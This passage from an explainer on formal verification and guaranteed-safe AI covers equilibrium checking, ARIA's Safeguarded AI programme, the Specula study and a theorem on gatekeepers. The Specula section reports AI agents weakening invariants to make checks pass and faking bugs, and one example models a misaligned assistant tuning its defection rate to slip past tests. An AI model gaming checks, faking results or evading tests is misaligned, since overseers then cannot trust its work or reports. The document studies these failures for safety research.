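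A third experiment, in which three agents had to divide five tasks, ended in agreement in only 1 of 24 attempts.

### Long-run averages

Many agents have goals about performance over time, such as a steady rate of deliveries. Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, adds such goals to ATL*. A mean payoff is the long-run average reward per step. In Najib's example, two robots must work together to carry pallets from two loading bays, while other traffic may block the aisle:

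```
<<robot1, robot2>> [average1 ≥ 1/3 and average2 ≥ 1/3]
  (always eventually delivery1) and
  (always eventually delivery2)
```

Each delivery earns 4 for its own bay, and each blockage costs both bays 1. In the worst case, a blockage precedes every delivery. If the robots alternate between the bays, every six steps contain two blockages and one delivery from each bay, so each bay earns 4 − 2 = 2, an average of 1/3 per step. Najib proves that the robots can't guarantee more than 1/3 for both bays.

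A single strategy must meet both the delivery condition and the averages, because a strategy that always serves the left bay can give that bay a high average while the right bay gets nothing. With a single average, checking is 2EXPTIME-complete, as it is for ATL*. With several averages and strategies that have unlimited memory, Najib leaves open whether checking is decidable and what its complexity is.

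A long-run average is a poor way to limit serious harm. An agent that leaks data at each of its first million steps and never again has the same average as one that never leaks, so the temporal part of the formula has to rule out the leaks.

### Learned strategies and neural perception

EVE and PRISM-games need a complete model of the system. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a method that doesn't. Each agent has an LTLf goal and a target probability of meeting it. For example, the goal might be that an intruder gets in without a collision, and the target that this happens in at least 80% of runs. A program compiles each goal into an automaton, which gives a reward at the end of a run if the goal holds. The agents then learn by trial and error.

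After training, the method uses new runs to estimate how often each goal holds, with confidence bounds. It also searches for ways one agent could gain by changing its strategy. The largest possible gain is called exploitability, and it is at most ε exactly when the strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium. The search is limited, so finding no large gain doesn't prove that none exists. The method also can't show that no suitable equilibrium exists.

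Kwiatkowska and colleagues extend their games to agents that observe the world through a neural network. The network turns exact positions and speeds into one of finitely many readings, and the agent chooses based on that reading. Their example has two aircraft with neural advisory systems like the one Akintunde and colleagues studied. It adds each pilot's trust in the advice, which has four levels and tends to fall when the pilot departs from the advice.

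With equilibrium strategies, the aircraft reached a safe vertical distance sooner than an analysis that assumes a hostile second pilot would predict. The improvement depends on both pilots wanting to avoid a collision, so it doesn't apply if either pilot is confused or hostile. The equilibrium method also handles only a fixed number of steps.

### Unknown goals, many equilibria and imperfect players

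All these methods require the agents' payoffs as input, and small errors in them can change the answer. In the junction example, suppose car 2 is reckless and loses only 4.5, instead of 1,000, when all three cars crash. It loses 5 if it yields to the other two, so it would rather go. In the best Nash equilibrium, car 2 then goes and the others yield.

Gutierrez and colleagues assume that users give agents their goals. That assumption is reasonable for a booking agent with written instructions, but less so for a model that may have acquired other goals in training. Kovařík and colleagues instead assign a probability to each goal the agent might have. Suppose the coding assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant defects at a fixed rate of 1%, passing 1,000 tests cuts that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. If it instead picks the rate that maximises the expected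 number of security holes, passing the same tests cuts the chance only to about 27%. An evaluator can repeat the calculation for other goals, though the agent's true goal may not be among those considered.

A game can also have several equilibria, and agents that choose separately may not settle on the same one. Selecting the equilibrium with the largest total payoff is useful when a designer assigns all the strategies, but it doesn't predict what independent agents will do. A-Nash avoids this choice by covering every equilibrium. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) studies the related question of whether a fixed system strategy meets the requirement against every rational response. If no fully rational response exists, Brice's alternative covers the responses that are as rational as possible, so a requirement can't pass just because there are no responses to check.

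Language models may not play any equilibrium. Allowing small mistakes through ε helps only if someone has measured how large the mistakes are, and a new version of the model may behave differently. Adalat and colleagues argue, however, that protecting against every possible behaviour is often too conservative. Gutierrez and colleagues present rational verification as a complement to ordinary checking. This suggests ensuring that requirements whose violation would be catastrophic hold whatever the other agents do, and using equilibrium analysis to address efficiency and cooperation.

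Nash equilibrium also covers only changes by one agent at a time, but several copies of the same model might change their behaviour together. Brice studies a stronger condition, the strong secure equilibrium, in which no group can harm another player without also harming one of its own members. Deciding whether a suitable equilibrium of this kind exists is PSPACE-complete for parity games. Tools such as EVE translate LTL goals into this standard form.

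## Safety stated over a model of the world

EVE and PRISM-games check a game that someone has already written down. For an AI that acts in the real world, what people most want to rule out is harm, and whether an output does harm depends on what happens afterwards. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building safety guarantees from three parts:

- A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world.
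- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The crosswind car example already had all three parts: the equations of motion, the rule about staying on the road, and the proof made with Marabou and Agda. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same three parts for AI systems that run infrastructure or do medical research. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme on this idea.

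### A requirement can mention only what the model contains

ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2024) includes real-time power dispatch, or matching electricity supply to demand from moment to moment, among its application areas. The British grid runs at 50 hertz, and its frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. A frequency event in August 2019 affected over a million customers, according to Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026).

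A specification written over a model of power stations, demand and frequency can express "the frequency stays above 49.8 Hz". It can't express "no hospital loses power" unless the model also contains hospitals and their connections, and "no patient dies" would need patients and backup generators too. "No harm" therefore covers only the harms that the model's variables can describe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to identify toxic molecules, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

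"Always above 49.8 Hz" would be too strict for the real grid. Watt-Logic's *NESO cutting exports during a low frequency event* (2026) calls 49.8 Hz the safe operational limit and reports that the frequency fell below it several times on one evening in June 2026. A quantitative requirement could be:

```
for every model m in M:
  in m, P≤0.0001 [within 30 minutes: low]
```

Here `low` means that the frequency has been below 49.8 Hz for a full minute, and `P` is the probability operator from PCTL. The numbers are illustrative. A year has 17,520 half-hours, so this limit would allow such an event in about 1.75 of them in an average year. Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to set limits of this kind, since no proof can determine how much risk is acceptable.

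### Probabilities that nobody knows exactly

M is a set of models because some probabilities are uncertain. For example, in its risk assessments, the British grid operator NESO takes the likelihood of single faults from recent records, but sets the likelihood of simultaneous faults conservatively because they are so rare.

Suppose `low` occurs only if a large power station fails and the reserve supply fails too. The station's chance of failing in a half-hour is between 0.02% and 0.1%, and the reserve fails 15% of the time, independently of the station. The chance of both failing is then between 0.003% and 0.015%. The requirement has to hold for every model in M, so it is false even though the middle of the range, 0.009%, is within the limit of 0.01%.

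A better reserve that fails 5% of the time lowers the worst case to 0.005%. But a storm could disable both the station and the reserve. If nobody knows how the two failures are related, the lowest safe upper limit is 0.1%, the chance that the station fails, which is ten times too high.

Uncertainty is called Bayesian if a single probability distribution can describe it, and Knightian if it needs a range or set instead. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as Knightian. The model lists what people might do, without probabilities, and the verifier has to account for every possibility, much as ATL accounts for whatever the other players do. This avoids predicting people, but if the list includes every driver charging a car at the same moment, there may be no controller that can meet the requirement.

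In a severe storm, the grid might fail whatever the controller does. The programme's current thesis, by its director, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, also calls for requirements that compare the AI's effect with doing nothing:

```
P[low, with the AI] ≤ P[low, if the AI does nothing] + 0.0001
```

PCTL can't express this property, because the property compares probabilities in two versions of the world. Someone also has to define "does nothing", since switching off every battery and leaving every battery at its last setting could have very different results.

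### Parts that fit together

No single team could model a national grid, so Ammann wants a common language for combining different kinds of models, such as differential equations, random processes and neural networks.

Proofs about different parts of a system also need to combine. Suppose a fleet of batteries is guaranteed to deliver 300 megawatts within a second whenever the grid's frequency drops below 49.9 Hz. A proof about the grid can use that guarantee without describing how the batteries work, and a new fleet only has to meet the same guarantee. If the guarantee in turn assumes a frequency above 49.5 Hz, the argument could become circular. To avoid this, the proof has to proceed through time, with each guarantee depending only on what the other part did earlier.

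Failure probabilities are simpler to combine. If each of two parts has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of violating its guarantee, the chance that at least one does is at most 2 in 10,000, whether or not the failures are independent.

### A certificate that a small program can check

Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but checking one can be easy. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. People then have to trust only that small program, even if an AI they don't trust found the proof.

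For example, suppose a grid keeps a store of emergency energy. Each hour the store gains one unit with a probability of at least 2/3, and otherwise loses one. It starts with 14 units, and the probability that it ever runs empty must be at most 1 in 10,000. This function is a certificate:

```
V(level) = (1/2)^level
```

A gain halves V and a loss doubles it. If the chance of a gain is exactly 2/3, the expected value of V after an hour is 2/3 × V/2 + 1/3 × 2V = V. If the chance is higher, the expected value is less than V. V equals 1 when the store is empty, and its expected value never rises, so the probability of ever running empty is at most V's starting value, 1 in 16,384.

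The checker has to verify only one step, but the result holds for unlimited time and for any probability of at least 2/3, even if that probability changes from hour to hour. These functions are called supermartingales, and they extend the barrier functions used for neural controllers to systems that involve chance.

However, the model has a serious flaw because it sets no maximum on the store. If the store has a maximum, however large, and the chance of a loss stays at 1/3, enough losses will eventually occur in a row to empty it, so the true probability of ever running empty is 1. The certificate is therefore useless for the real store, even though it is valid for the model. With a maximum of 30 units and a time limit of one year, the same function gives a correct upper bound of about 1 in 15,700 on the probability of running empty.

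A real guarantee therefore has to state the conditions its model assumes. For instance, NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) assesses risk at a minimum inertia of 102 gigavolt-ampere seconds. Inertia is the energy stored in spinning machines, and it slows changes in frequency. Ammann wants monitors that check during operation whether observations still fit the model.

### What the programme has delivered

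ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, 15 active and 7 closed, on topics such as certificates for temporal logic, logics for machine learning and ways to combine probabilistic systems. Together, the projects are meant to produce mainly a dissertation-length definition of the common language, which Ammann still described as an aim in May 2026. Parts of the theory have appeared separately. Ammann cites an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a project. It is about combining Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system settles down.

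The grid work is also at an early stage. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries through reinforcement learning, which lacks the safety guarantees that grid operators need. The project has produced a learning method for large groups of devices and demonstrated that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid's frequency by limiting their power use. It still aims to add the programme's verification method.

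In November 2025, ARIA cancelled part of the programme, a plan to give £18 million to one organisation to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs, and moved the money to the tools. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

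The original plan was also to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. Under the current thesis, large numbers of AI agents would instead write models, specifications and proofs, while people review the specifications and assumptions. The first application is cybersecurity, where modelling the outside world is least difficult. ARIA's 2024 call described verified software as highly suitable for a simplified version of the method, since the world model can stay implicit in the specification. The call still set the field aside because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable.

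### AI-written models of software

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on how well AI agents write such models. Its system reads a program's code and documents and writes a state machine and invariants in TLA+, a specification language for systems with many interacting parts. A checker then searches the state machine for violations of the invariants, and the agents try to reproduce each one in the real program.

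Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems, including the MongoDB database, 200 of them by checking the models. A run took a median of 3.7 hours and cost $57, whereas the researchers' earlier handwritten specifications had taken months. On five of the systems, Claude Opus 4.8 found 62 bugs with Specula and 2 without its tools and procedures.

On their own, agents often made a check pass by weakening invariants or making the state machine too permissive. In one case, several servers had to keep identical logs, and a recorded run didn't fit the model. The agent changed the model to let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. The recorded run then fitted, but a delayed message could delete an entry that the servers had already agreed on.

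Specula catches such mistakes with two checks. It tests whether the model allows the recorded runs, which exposes models that are too strict, and whether the model satisfies the invariants, which exposes models that are too permissive. Agents had to repair the model for all 48 systems and revise invariants for 36 of them.

Checking against invariants works only if the invariants are right, and weakening one is sometimes correct. Replicated databases usually require a majority of servers to save an entry to disk before any server reports it as committed. MongoDB can deliberately relax this requirement and count entries held in memory, so Specula wrote a weaker invariant and cited the code's history as evidence. If the relaxation had been a bug, the same change would have hidden it. About 87% of the invariants rest partly on the code and its comments, which are better evidence of what a program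 does than of what it should do.

An invariant that is too weak makes a bug finder miss a bug, but a safety guarantee that relies on it can certify a dangerous system as safe. Cheng and colleagues say that Specula offers no formal guarantee that its models or invariants are complete. Specula's reliability also depends on the AI it uses. With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, it found only 10 of the 62 bugs, and in six cases the agent faked a bug by putting the running program into an illegal state.

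A model of the grid would be harder to test than a model of a program. Specula can read the code and rerun the program with a chosen order of events. The weather and drivers' habits have no source code to read, and operators can't cause a blackout to test the model. Games are easier because fixed rules determine everything that happens. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), AI agents wrote models of 25 public games, with machine-checked proofs.

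### Is the world too complicated?

The main objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that no model of the world can be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is correct but can be weak. With ε at 1 in 1,000, a proof about 1,000 steps guarantees safety with a probability of only 37%. Raising that to 99.9% requires justifying an ε of about 1 in a million.

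Advocates of formal world models argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This argument is inconclusive because the AI's predictions may be in a form that nobody can audit, and because a guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong, while an attacker needs only one plan that works. Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

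Vague harms are also hard to specify. Whether a chatbot's medical advice does harm depends on the patient, what the patient does next and what counts as harm. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may work until an AI starts optimising for it. A specification can instead use a neural network to recognise harm, but the proof then covers only what the network classifies as harm, as with the rule about misleading messages.

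Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that need no general definition of harm, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. In its 2024 call, ARIA likewise asked for areas where the science is settled and small differences in starting conditions don't make predictions unreliable.

This is a good answer for a grid controller or a DNA synthesiser, but a much less convincing one for a general-purpose assistant, which can affect the world through anything it tells anyone. Proofs about narrow systems can still limit the damage such an assistant does, for example by making the systems it might attack more secure. Ammann now emphasises this kind of protection more.

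### No finite rulebook certifies every safe program

Even when everyone agrees on the rule and the model is exact, computation sets a limit. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. The theorem, from November 2026, makes three assumptions:

- The programming language can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory.
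- The rule concerns visible behaviour, such as "never open the safe".
- Every approval rests on a certificate that a program can check in finite time.

Under these assumptions, no finite set of rules can approve every safe program and no unsafe one. The proof takes an arbitrary program A and builds a program B that simulates A in isolation and opens the safe if A stops. B is therefore safe exactly when A never stops. If every safe program had a certificate, one could run A while searching through all possible certificates for B. Either A would stop or a certificate would turn up, so this procedure would always determine whether A stops, which Turing proved no procedure can do.

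A second construction gives a specific safe program that a given rulebook can't approve. The program searches for a certificate that approves the program itself, and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe. A rulebook that approves only safe programs therefore can't approve this one, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checker.

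"Never open the safe" is a safety property, so watching the program eventually reveals any violation. For the liveness property "every customer eventually gets an answer", a finite record can't confirm a violation. It can't confirm compliance either, because there is always another customer to check.

The wording of the approval rule for refunds affects what a finite record can confirm. A finite record can confirm `(not refund) until approved`, because approval settles whether the rule holds. The corrected version also accepts runs with no approval and no refund, but a finite record can't confirm it when neither has happened yet.

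A time limit makes every such rule decidable, but it doesn't make checking fast. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. To be right about every program, a checker therefore needs roughly as much time as the program is allowed.

Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs and found that 1.6% of those with a settled verdict were unsafe. Watching the programs for 128 steps caught all the unsafe ones. This result is less reassuring for a gatekeeper checking programs from an AI that may be trying to get past it.

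### Systems built to be provable

The theorem leaves several practical options, each with a price:

| Approach | Example | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Approve only programs that are simple enough to analyse | eBPF, which checks small programs before they run inside an operating system | rejects some safe programs |
| Require a proof with each program | proof-carrying code | rejects safe programs that come without a proof |
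| Limit the amount of computation | Ethereum, which gives each transaction a computing budget | the rule covers only what happens within the limit |
| Block the forbidden action when it occurs | a runtime monitor | stops programs midway instead of approving them in advance |

Guaranteed Safe AI mostly follows the second approach. Its supporters can have an AI design a system and its proof together, and reject anything without a valid proof, so they don't need to certify every safe program. The theorem doesn't refute this plan, but it rules out a gatekeeper that accepts every safe system.

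Requiring programs to halt on every input does not make their safety decidable. For example, a program could receive a number n, simulate program A for n steps, and open the safe if A has stopped by then. This program always halts, but it is safe on all inputs exactly when A never stops, so no algorithm can decide the safety of every program of this kind. Either the language must also exclude such programs, as Cedar does by leaving out general loops, or each program must come with a proof of safety.

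A safety check can reject many safe systems. Pérez-Acle tested a very simple rule, that the forbidden action must appear nowhere in the system, on every possible state machine of a certain type. 71.9% of the safe machines with three states passed, but only 47.3% of those with five did. More would pass under a more careful analysis.

Rejecting an unproven program can also be dangerous. A gatekeeper can safely refuse to run one on a laptop, but a power grid needs some decision every second. Ammann therefore describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and wants the proof to cover all three together. The backup must be able to keep the grid stable from any state in which the monitor might hand over control.
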